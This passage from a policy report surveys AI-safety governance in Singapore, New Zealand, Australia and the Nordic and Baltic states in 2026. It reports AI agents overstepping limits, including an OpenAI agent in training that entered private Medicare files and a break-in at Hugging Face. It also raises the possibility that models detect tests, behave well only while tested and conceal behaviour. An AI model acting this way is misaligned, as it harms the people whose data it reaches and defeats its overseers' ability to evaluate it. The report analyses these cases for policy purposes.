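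A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The paper adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. It also describes a newer problem, which is that developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, though nobody has verified that the supervising systems are trustworthy. It calls assessing loss-of-control risk more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, but it also reports credible fears that some AI systems might soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

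These agendas cover the subject in much more depth than the national strategy does, and staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government's digital industry and media agency, helped write both agendas. An assessor could reasonably credit Singapore with knowing about the risk. The agendas don't settle who pays for the research or what the government would do if the research failed.

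### What the safety institute tests

In 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. Its initial areas of interest are testing, safe model design and deployment, content assurance, and governance. The institute, which calls itself Singapore AISI, partners with IMDA.

Singapore does much of its testing jointly with other countries. The institute's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises an evaluation with South Korea's institute, in which the two gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work and checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data. Agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data, so a company that checked only the finished work would miss the failure. A larger exercise included institutes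 and government offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led the tests for data leaks and fraud, and the UK led those for cybersecurity.

Data leaks and fraud are ordinary commercial risks, far less severe than human extinction. But the testers are learning to examine how an agent got its result, which is also how they would detect an agent that cheats or hides what it has done. That experience is useful for a small country, even if Singapore has not yet applied it to the most dangerous capabilities.

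The institute's larger difficulty is access to models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model could find unknown software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. The Singaporean government was not one of those partners, but Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the government was working with partners that had access, Tech Wire Asia reported. On 12 June 2026, IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft on developing ways to test AI models, including their safety in different languages. They also agreed to explore how Singapore could get access to frontier models for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026).

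### Guidance for companies that use AI

Singapore has no general AI law. The government published a voluntary governance framework for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026, which it describes as the first by any government. Under the newer framework, organisations should limit what an agent can access and do, require human approval for riskier actions, test the agent before deployment and monitor it afterwards, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. The digital ministry, MDDI, says they should also make named people responsible for oversight. In October the ministry was reviewing its frameworks again to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

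Other programmes help companies follow this advice. AI Verify is a toolkit the government developed for testing AI systems. By May 2026, independent firms had tested 30 real applications in 14 sectors through a related scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. That month Teo announced an accreditation programme for testing firms, described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. A bank that uses these programmes will probably have safer agents, but it did not train the underlying model and may not be able to tell if the model has learned to conceal its behaviour.

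Some binding rules do apply. When an MP asked in October 2025 how the government planned to regulate agents capable of unforeseen behaviour, the MDDI (2025) pointed to existing laws on personal data, workplace fairness and broadcasting. In February the MDDI (2026) said it preferred guidance because testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. In the 2026 update to its strategy, the government goes a little further. It is assessing whether it needs a general AI law and "will not hesitate to regulate or legislate where necessary and effective".

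An MP then asked what would make regulation necessary. MDDI (2026) answered that this depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures address that harm effectively. This is a sensible test for a biased hiring tool, because officials can study the complaints and tighten the rules. It works less well for loss of control, where the first clear proof that existing measures are ineffective might come too late to help.

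### Why Singapore chose this mix

Singapore's economy depends heavily on foreign technology companies. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion there by 2028, and Microsoft plans to invest S$7 billion by 2029. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have research laboratories there, more than 70 companies have opened AI centres, and OpenAI helped to build a chatbot that guides citizens to public services. The Chinese company Alibaba worked on the national language model, and Huawei is helping to train workers. Strict rules for frontier developers would put some of this investment and cooperation at risk, so a government that wants Singapore to be an AI hub has a reason to try guidance first.

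Singapore also depends on foreign developers for the models themselves. In July 2026 an MP asked how Singapore would secure access to frontier AI after an American order barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The MDDI (2026) replied that such access was helpful for specific uses, including advanced research. Singapore has little leverage over developers, because it needs their models more than they need a market of six million people.

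Singapore also has influence as a host. It convenes the Forum of Small States, co-wrote an AI playbook for small countries, and will chair ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, in 2027. It has working relationships with both AI powers, the United States and China. In October 2023 IMDA and the American standards institute, NIST, finished mapping AI Verify onto NIST's risk management framework, according to a ministerial reply reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). The contributors to the 2026 research agenda include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, a group that few other places could have brought together.

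Technical competence probably matters here as much as neutrality. Researchers have more reason to come if the hosts can discuss evaluation methods with them, and an institute that runs its own tests gives the hosts something to contribute. The drawback is that a document acceptable to competitors from both countries will tend to leave out whatever divides them. They can all accept research on oversight, but would find it much harder to agree on a proposal to limit the training of new models.

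### Ministers' statements on extreme risk

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government had studied "rogue sentient AI" and had safeguards against the damage it could do to defence, finance or transport. MDDI (2026) answered that there was no evidence of sentience in current systems and that the government had not specifically studied it. That was a fair answer on sentience, but an AI system could get out of control without being sentient.

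Ministers became much more direct after the summer's break-ins. On 17 September Teo wrote that AI would eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, which has thousands of standards and regulations (The Straits Times, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Five days later Wong announced that he supported the September 2026 Call. He explained that the risks cross borders and that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight" (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

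The clearest statement on existential risk came in Teo's written reply to Parliament on 6 October. She wrote that the government neither dismisses "catastrophic or even extinction-level" risks nor assumes that they will materialise. According to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, Singapore will therefore monitor the evidence closely, build the technical ability to understand advanced systems, and work with other countries on measures against severe risks as the evidence develops.

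An assessor can treat this as Singapore's position in late 2026, and it is more definite than the one in the strategy. Its weakness is the phrase about evidence, because Teo did not say what finding would lead the government to do more, or who would make that decision. She did announce that the government was studying stronger measures for essential services and other high-risk uses, including independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work.

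Singapore has been bolder in its international proposals. At the UN on 26 September, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, argued that it was too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China were speeding up. He called for institutions to set safeguards and standards, and proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). On 12 October, Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*).

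### Whether voluntary rules are enough

Singapore's approach can be criticised because none of its guidance binds the companies whose models might get out of control. The guidance does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to let the safety institute test a model before release. In October, the MP Alex Yam asked whether frontier developers were obliged to notify the authorities promptly of cyber incidents. The 2026 research agenda partly supports the criticism, stating that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

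Teo replied that the government asks developers for information and access where appropriate but does not require it. She argued that access to a model does not necessarily give a complete picture of the risks, and that a rigid requirement "could even be counter-productive" if companies then shared less. The first argument is weak because an incomplete picture is a reason to ask for more information as well, and hardly a reason to leave access to the company's discretion. The second is stronger because Anthropic had already shown with Mythos that a developer can leave Singapore out, and a requirement from one small market might make that more likely.

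But a duty to report incidents would burden a company much less than opening its models to inspection. Australia learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into its health database in June, and Singapore could face a similar delay. The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies* quotes Tan's answer in Parliament that Singaporean organisations cannot wait for others to tell them about an attack, and that anyone can download an open-weight model and adapt it for harmful purposes. He is right that a reporting duty would do little about such attackers, but it would still help with the kind of incident Australia had. Teo's reply left this possibility open, as the government is considering whether it needs further reporting arrangements. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said on 13 October that Singapore and several other countries were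 seeking greater transparency from frontier companies, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026).

This policy is in some tension with the Call. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the leaders who signed it want mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Two weeks after Wong signed, Teo explained why Singapore does not require such access at home. The two positions are compatible if the government believes that a developer can ignore one small country but not thirty acting together. But Singapore's protection would then depend on an agreement that does not yet exist, and neither the United States nor China has signed the Call.

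### Influence abroad

There is little evidence that Singapore's approach has changed anything in other countries. In its own update, the government describes the 2025 Consensus as internationally cited, but citations don't show that anyone funded different research or trained a model differently. Teo was encouraged that OpenAI had highlighted the safety institute in an article on building safety standards, but this shows little more than that the company knows about the institute's work.

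The organisers of the 2026 meeting set themselves a harder goal, to drive enough investment in safety research for it to keep pace with AI capabilities. They reported that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts more than a year after the first Consensus. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed in 2026, the year of the Hugging Face break-in.

Technical standards are a more promising route. Singapore is helping to draft ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI, which its government expects to be the first of its kind. If large customers start to require it, developers abroad may have to follow test methods that Singaporean officials helped to write, even if Singapore passes no law. Even if the standard considerably improves ordinary testing, it may do little about a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only until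 the test ends.

Wong's latest proposal would be easier to check. On 28 October, after a virtual meeting of leaders who support the Call, he suggested that interested countries begin a pilot programme to share reports of AI incidents, including near misses. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* quotes his hope that this would "build confidence before moving towards a wider framework". A few willing governments could start a pilot, but the most useful reports would have to come from frontier developers.

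## New Zealand: a strategy for adoption and a dispute over what it leaves out

New Zealand has a little over five million people, slightly fewer than Singapore, but its government has done much less than Singapore's about extreme risks from AI. Its first national AI strategy, published in July 2025, does not mention existential risk, catastrophic risk or loss of control. Two local researchers had been asking for a policy on such risks since 2017. AI became an election issue in September 2026, though the parties talked mostly about jobs, deepfakes and data centres. In early December New Zealand still had only a caretaker government, so its position had not changed since before the Hugging Face break-in.

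### Risk in the 2025 strategy

New Zealand was the last OECD country to publish an AI strategy. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) wrote *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to persuade private firms to use more AI. The government reasons that building a foundation model often costs hundreds of millions of dollars and favours large economies, so a small country does better by adapting other people's models to its farms, hospitals and schools. In the foreword, the minister says generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, an estimate that comes from Microsoft, which sells the technology.

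MBIE discusses risk mainly in the strategy's chapter on barriers to uptake. Some firms worry about privacy, security and bias, and MBIE offers them guidance on responsible use. Others doubt that AI will pay for itself, which MBIE blames partly on media coverage that "often emphasises dystopian scenarios". This is the closest the strategy comes to existential risk. MBIE treats such scenarios as a barrier to uptake and doesn't discuss whether any of them could happen.

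The government calls its approach to regulation "light-touch". New Zealand already has laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights, and they apply whatever technology a firm uses. Parliament can update them when new risks appear, and meanwhile firms know the rules and can invest. The government has also adopted the OECD's AI principles, one of which concerns robustness, security and safety, but MBIE says the principles require no regulation beyond existing law.

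Like Singapore's voluntary guidance, this approach suits ordinary harms such as biased lending better than loss of control, which might not leave time to change the law. MBIE's guidance is also for local firms, but the companies most likely to cause a loss of control are American or Chinese developers. The government has also promised investors stable policy, which will make it harder to impose new duties quickly after a warning.

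The strategy does leave room for diplomacy. The government says it will focus on international initiatives that serve the national interest, including those that improve global security or protect people from "harmful or negligent AI use". A minister could cite that line to justify joining talks on frontier models. MBIE's examples are much more modest: a NZ$12 million research programme with Singapore on healthy ageing, and a 2027 meeting of digitally advanced governments. The strategy does not mention the Seoul Ministerial Statement on models that might evade human oversight, which New Zealand had supported fourteen months earlier.

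Businesses welcomed the strategy, while critics called it a "dangerous path forward" and "worryingly light" on ethics, according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025). Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, similarly complained in *NZ's new AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'* (2025) that the government had neglected ethical and social risks.

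### National risk documents

Most of what is publicly known about how New Zealand's official risk documents treat such threats comes from two critics, Matt Boyd, who runs a small research company, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago. In *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021), they found that the 2019 National Disaster Resilience Strategy concentrated on natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis, and mentioned neither global catastrophic nor existential risks.

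The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also has a secret national risk register, which apparently lists 42 risks, from natural and technological hazards to malicious threats and economic crises. After the 2019 Christchurch mosque attacks, officials released a partial summary of the entry on terrorism, but only because a journalist had filed an information request. People outside the government cannot tell whether loss of control over AI is one of the 42 risks.

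Publishing the register would not guarantee that it covered AI properly. Britain publishes its own, and in 2021 Boyd and Wilson noted that it mentioned AI once, in passing. But outsiders could see how little it said about AI and argue about it, which they cannot do with New Zealand's.

In August 2025 the prime minister's department and the environment ministry published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025), in *New government document on hazards*, praised its shift from reacting to disasters towards preparing for them. The briefing covers earthquakes, tsunamis, local volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms, but leaves out catastrophes caused by AI, including pandemics engineered with its help.

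The briefing covers solar storms, so rarity alone cannot explain why it leaves out an AI catastrophe. The lack of any precedent for an AI catastrophe, which officials could cite as a difference from solar storms, is a weak reason to leave the risk out of a document about the long term.

### Boyd and Wilson's proposals

Boyd and Wilson have made their case mainly in the Wellington journal *Policy Quarterly*. In their first article on AI, in 2017, they listed existential risk alongside bias, job losses and the influence of AI on the media. In the next, Boyd and Wilson (2018) argued that New Zealand needed an agreed way to value future lives, because that value affects how much prevention is worth. If only people now alive count, the loss from human extinction would be about eight billion lives. If future generations also count, the loss is vastly greater, and even a tiny reduction in the risk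 could justify a lot of spending.

Many people distrust arguments that depend on enormous numbers of unborn people, and Boyd and Wilson have since argued that the case doesn't need such arguments. In later work, summarised in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025), they counted only harm to people alive today and discounted future losses, and still found that the risks missing from national registers were too large to ignore. This is a better argument to put to a finance ministry, although it still needs a probability for each catastrophe, and there is no agreed figure for AI.

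Boyd and Wilson made their most detailed proposals on AI in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They described six dangers without an adequate policy response: the erosion of democracy, AI-supported totalitarianism, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats, artificial general intelligence with badly specified goals, and risks nobody has thought of yet. They did not consider artificial general intelligence particularly urgent at the time, but they cited a survey in which experts put a 50 per cent chance on human-level AI by 2040. They asked policymakers to agree on when they would start to think about artificial general intelligence and which signals would make them start sooner.

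Meeting that request would have taken almost no resources. The strategy MBIE published five years later contains no such signals, so ministers had no agreed test to apply when AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026.

Boyd and Wilson's main recommendation in 2020 was a dedicated government unit with technical experts, historians, social scientists and ethicists. It would follow research abroad, send staff to leading institutes, run simulation exercises to find gaps in the law, and advise diplomats. They suggested spending about 0.01 per cent of GDP in the first year, roughly NZ$25 million, or about NZ$5 per resident. The money would cover other catastrophic risks as well as AI. By comparison, the government spends NZ$1.2 billion a year on science, innovation and technology, according to MBIE's strategy.

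They proposed three possible homes for the unit: the prime minister's department, the foreign ministry or MBIE. A year later they had become more sceptical of ordinary departments, because officials are busy with daily work and think their own department's risks are the important ones, and short election cycles discourage long-term planning. In the 2021 article they therefore wanted a body that was independent of party politics, open about its work and able to compare all extreme risks. By 2025 they were suggesting a chief risk officer or a parliamentary commissioner.

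A drawback of independence is that a commissioner outside government can publish an embarrassing report but can't order a power company to install manual controls or tell a hospital to disconnect its computers. Only ministers and their departments can do that. New Zealand would probably need both an outside critic and a minister responsible for responding to the critic's reports.

In their 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson also suggest preparing by having people oversee critical systems, giving those systems "kill switches", and building infrastructure in separate modules so that one failure doesn't bring down the rest. Most of their advice, however, is about keeping food, fuel, water and communications going if world trade collapses. New Zealand is remote and grows plenty of food, so it might survive a nuclear winter or a pandemic better than most countries, but it depends on imported fuel and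 machinery.

These preparations would help if an AI-driven cyberattack stopped shipping or payments for months, but they would help much less in an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Distance protects an island from fallout and infection, but New Zealand uses the same networks and AI models as everyone else. If AI systems had taken power from people everywhere else, they would have no obvious reason to leave New Zealand alone. Boyd and Wilson group AI with other global catastrophes because many of the same supplies and backup systems would be useful, which makes sense for disasters the country could recover from. For loss of control, their proposals on international cooperation and early warning matter more.

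Little has come of this. The 2025 draft briefing shows that officials now accept the general argument for planning ahead, which Boyd and Wilson count as progress. But eight years after their first article, Boyd and Wilson were still asking for a responsible body, and the government's long-term thinking about hazards still left out AI.

Public opinion doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The Otago Daily Times' *Govt urged to prep for risks* describes a survey by Wilson and his colleagues of more than 1,000 New Zealanders, in which 66 per cent wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophic risks and 60 per cent favoured a commission or agency to monitor them. Support crossed party lines. The questions grouped rogue AI with bioweapons and nuclear war, though, so the figures don't show how many people would want a plan for AI alone. Politicians have been less interested, and Scoop's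 *Will NZ's Next Government Face Up To Future Catastrophic Risks?* reports that Wilson judged their concern inadequate after the Public Health Communication Centre surveyed the five parties in Parliament before the 2023 election.

### AI in the 2026 election campaign

A larger group of critics wanted regulation mainly because of harm that AI was already doing. In August 2025, New Zealand AI experts wrote an open letter asking the government to regulate AI and create a body responsible for it. Nine months later, three of them complained in *NZ’s approach to AI continues to favour slop over substance* (McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway, 2026) that almost nothing had happened. Of the political parties they had contacted, only the Greens had signed. They also reported that the government had decided not to send an observer to that year's international summit on military AI, which New Zealand had attended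 before. They cited polling in which 81 per cent of New Zealanders thought AI regulation was necessary and only 34 per cent were willing to trust AI. Their examples of harm were suicides, delusions, sexual images and help with planning mass killings. They mentioned long-term "AI safety risks" only briefly.

The main opposition party, Labour, published its AI policy on 9 September 2026. It promised an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, a senior minister responsible for AI, and an online safety regulator with a wider mandate than the one the government had proposed. Labour would also work with Australia on common standards and with Pacific countries on safety and security, according to FutureFive's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026). In its own statement, *Election 2026* (2026), Labour accused the governing National Party of leaving too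 many decisions to big technology companies.

Labour's office would have filled one gap that Boyd and Wilson identified by making somebody in government responsible for AI. It would have sat in the first department they suggested in 2020. But its announced tasks were to coordinate policy, develop standards and plan for the workforce, and Labour intended to pay for it from existing resources. The office could have taken on catastrophic risk later, but the policy did not require it to.

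The Greens also promised regulation, including environmental assessments for large data centres and limits on automated decisions in public services. The Otago Daily Times' *'We don't work for AI': Greens pledge to regulate artificial intelligence* reported that their co-leader, Chlöe Swarbrick, said that nothing about the technology was inevitable, including "claims of existential destruction by tech billionaires". She left open whether she thought such destruction was possible. Her remark shows that the subject is awkward for the left in New Zealand partly because the best-known people warning about it are also selling AI.

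After the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, the Science Media Centre asked New Zealand experts whether this was a good idea (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*). *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026) included related views from four academics. Lensen said he would love to see a global agreement but found it hard to imagine. He compared AI with climate change, where countries had missed the Paris Agreement's 1.5-degree goal, and with the ozone layer, where the Montreal Protocol worked because there was a clear alternative and action cost much less. Kevin Shedlock, a computer scientist at the same university, thought it was too late to turn back.

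Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, was a little more hopeful about agreements, since rival states had managed to limit nuclear technology. But she was cautious about putting frontier models at the centre of the discussion, because sexualised deepfakes were already hurting people. She is right about the deepfakes, but it is less clear whether attention to frontier risk would delay a law against them, because the two problems need different officials and different rules. They are more likely to compete for ministers' time.

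Several of the academics wanted a national AI office or institute. Alistair Knott, also of Victoria University of Wellington, argued that New Zealand needed one to take part properly in international discussions. If so, the country has less need to choose between domestic oversight and global cooperation. Without people who understand frontier models, New Zealand's diplomats would have little to contribute to an agreement, and its regulators would have trouble checking whether anyone followed it.

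Others wanted the government to start with the worst dangers. In *Prioritise the greatest risks*, Gillespie (2026) offered three principles for a stronger national strategy on global AI risk. As his title indicates, he disagreed with Mudgway about where to begin.

Lensen had suggested that New Zealand regain its moral leadership by joining other middle powers. Within a week, Norway and Finland created an opportunity to do so by launching the September 2026 Call. The prime ministers of Australia and Canada were among the first to sign, The Independent Singapore reported, but New Zealand was not an original signatory. The academics' doubts about a pact to slow AI do not obviously apply to the Call, whose signatories seek testing, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents.

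### The election result and the government's position

New Zealanders voted on 7 November, and the Electoral Commission declared the final result on 27 November. The governing parties won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. National won 40, the libertarian ACT 13 and the populist New Zealand First 12. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and Opportunity, a centrist party new to Parliament, won the other seven. Opportunity is not aligned with either side, although Te Ao Māori News' *LIVE* (2026) counted it with the left and called the result a tie at 65 each.

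Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, acknowledged that Opportunity's seats would not be enough to put his party in power. AP's *Deadlocked Final Result In New Zealand's Election Leaves Centrist Newcomer* (2026) concluded that only the National leader and sitting prime minister, Christopher Luxon, had a viable path to a majority, and that he needed all three smaller parties. *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (Chapman, 2026) reported that talks were continuing on 1 December. Reuters' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds ‘constructive’ coalition talks with Opportunity’s Wong* reported that analysts thought they could last into 2027.

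Luxon leads a caretaker government until the parties agree, and it cannot make significant decisions on its own except in an emergency, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). The 2025 strategy therefore remained the government's policy in early December 2026. Labour's Office of AI is unlikely to be created as proposed unless one of the governing parties changes sides or adopts the idea. The coalition agreement will be the first place to look for a new position, since the parties can negotiate over policies as well as ministerial posts.

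### Australia's response to the OpenAI breach

Australia, with about five times New Zealand's population, moved much faster, largely because of the OpenAI agent's break-in that June. The agent, a prototype model still in training, was looking for access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and got into a section that held private files. OpenAI's warning did not come until September and went to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

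Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The federal police did not open a criminal investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

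The government ordered a rapid review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations and published them on 10 November, but kept the full report secret on security grounds. One recommendation was to consider compulsory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Another was to make it a criminal offence for a company to develop a model that behaves harmfully and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

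On the same day the government announced that it would legislate for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six proposed duties:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
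- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise. The first duty is relevant to the June breach because the model was still in training, so a law that covered only released products would not have applied.

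Much of the plan is still undecided. The government has not said which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as a serious risk or an incident, or what "rapidly" means. It also has to decide how far it may use a company's own report against it. A parliamentary committee had recommended wider limits on such use, so that companies would come forward early. Without those limits, the threat of criminal penalties could make a company slower to admit that its model had done something wrong. The government expected to give more detail by the end of 2026 and introduce a bill in 2027.

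### What New Zealand could gain from Australia's rules

Even if New Zealand did nothing, it would benefit somewhat from an Australian law. Developers mostly offer the same models in both countries, so if an evaluation in Australia led a company to fix a dangerous fault, New Zealanders would be safer too. New Zealand officials could also read the safety frameworks that the law required companies to publish.

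If New Zealand passed duties matching those in Australia's proposal, it could ask more of AI developers. Singapore's government worries that developers will withhold information or access from a small country that makes demands of its own. That risk is smaller if a developer already meets the same demands in Australia, because complying a second time takes little extra work. Matching rules could also entitle New Zealand to be told about incidents directly. Australia's proposal requires companies to notify only the Australian government, so an AI agent could break into a New Zealand hospital's records without anyone having to tell New Zealand.

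New Zealand could apply one lesson from Australia without legislation. It could give every frontier developer the contact details of an office that answers at any hour, and decide in advance which minister and security agency that office would call. A caretaker government could probably do this as normal business.

Independent evaluation would be harder to share. New Zealand lacks the specialists to repeat Australia's tests, so it would depend on the Australian institute's results. Developers would want to keep some of those results confidential. New Zealand could send staff to work at the institute, much as Boyd and Wilson proposed in 2020 for research institutes abroad. They also see Australia as an obvious partner for assessing risks that cross borders.

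Aligning with Australia's law would not give New Zealand a say in where Australia sets its thresholds or when it enforces them. New Zealand would also have less bargaining power than Australia, which has a larger market and is trying to attract data centres and model training, partly to gain influence over developers. OpenAI is already involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney. The law also might not reach a developer that does no business in Australia, and neither government could switch off a model running in California.

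New Zealand would also still have to do its own emergency planning if Australia set rules for AI developers. If an AI system disrupted the country's power grid or payment systems, New Zealand officials would have to decide what to disconnect, who had the authority to order it, and how people would buy food in the meantime.

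## Norway, Finland, Iceland and the Baltic states: calling for international control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, which have fewer than six million people each, launched the September 2026 Call at the United Nations. Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia were among the first to join them. The leaders want independent experts to test frontier models before release and the UN's members to consider a new international institution for AI. At home, some of these governments were mainly trying to get more people to use AI, and the Call does not oblige any of them to change a national strategy.

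### How the Call came about

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was reacting to warnings from AI companies. In mid-September he argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). A week earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had written that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone within the next decade. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow down.

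Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, agreed to act together at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, that was officially about the Arctic. According to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), they then spent about a week calling other governments, and Støre flew to Canada to discuss the matter with Prime Minister Mark Carney. The text they produced is under 300 words long, and twenty governments probably could not have agreed on much more detail in a week.

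*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is available in full on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. They add that leading scientists and executives fear development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders call these risks "serious" and insist that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They do not use the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction".

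Stubb's office went further in its own press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). It cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks now facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. So the organisers, or at least their staff, had the worst outcomes in mind and left them out of the text that others had to sign. This was sensible diplomacy, because nobody could dispute that the break-ins had happened, whereas a sentence on extinction might have put some governments off. As a result, a signature on the Call is good evidence that a government worries about losing control of AI, but weak evidence that it accepts a risk to humanity's survival.

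### The three demands

The leaders' first demand is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The leaders do not promise a law, though only a law can make testing mandatory for unwilling companies.

A check before release would also have come too late to stop the incidents that prompted this demand. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in training or under test, and so was the one that got into Australia's health database. Safety protocols could include secure test environments, but the leaders do not mention them. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, addressed this gap more directly in an open letter on 13 October. They wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first,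 under independent oversight, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

The Call's second demand is that governments and regional organisations coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This access may be the most useful part of the Call for a small state. Iceland has about 400,000 people and will never have a large team testing frontier models, so it needs results from somebody it trusts.

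The third is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A Norwegian summary by the news agency NTB, published by the broadcaster NRK, described a stronger body that would summon the states that cross the limits. Under the English text, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, but no particular state would have to answer for it.

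The Call is not binding, creates no agency or global testing regime, and defines no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. It also does not specify who would pay for the institution or what governments could do once convened.

Setting the thresholds is the hardest technical part, and without them the institution would have no basis for deciding when to call its meeting. Governments could base them on the computing power used to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure but only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. They could instead use test results, which measure danger more directly but are less reliable, since a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do.

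The leaders also avoided asking for a slowdown. Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he preferred to cooperate. Støre came a little closer, saying that frontier development must go at a pace that lets people keep control (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026). If the current pace is already too fast for that, his condition implies slowing down.

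### Who signed and who did not

Twenty-two people signed at the launch: two from Finland, one from each of 19 other countries, and the president of the European Commission. Ten of the 20 countries have fewer than ten million people: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Ireland, Moldova, Bahrain and Singapore. The other ten are Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

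The ten small states have roughly 36 million people between them, fewer than Canada alone. Their signatures broaden the Call's support and could help in a UN vote, but they give it hardly any power over developers. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, as Stanciuc noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Nor had Russia, so the Call had no signatures from the five permanent members of the Security Council. Sweden and Lithuania, close neighbours of the organisers, were also not on the first list.

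According to The Independent Singapore, nine more countries joined shortly afterwards, bringing the total to about thirty. The United States and China had still not joined by the end of October.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. He told NTB that because nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs, the world got the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agency whose routines and controls make everyone safer.

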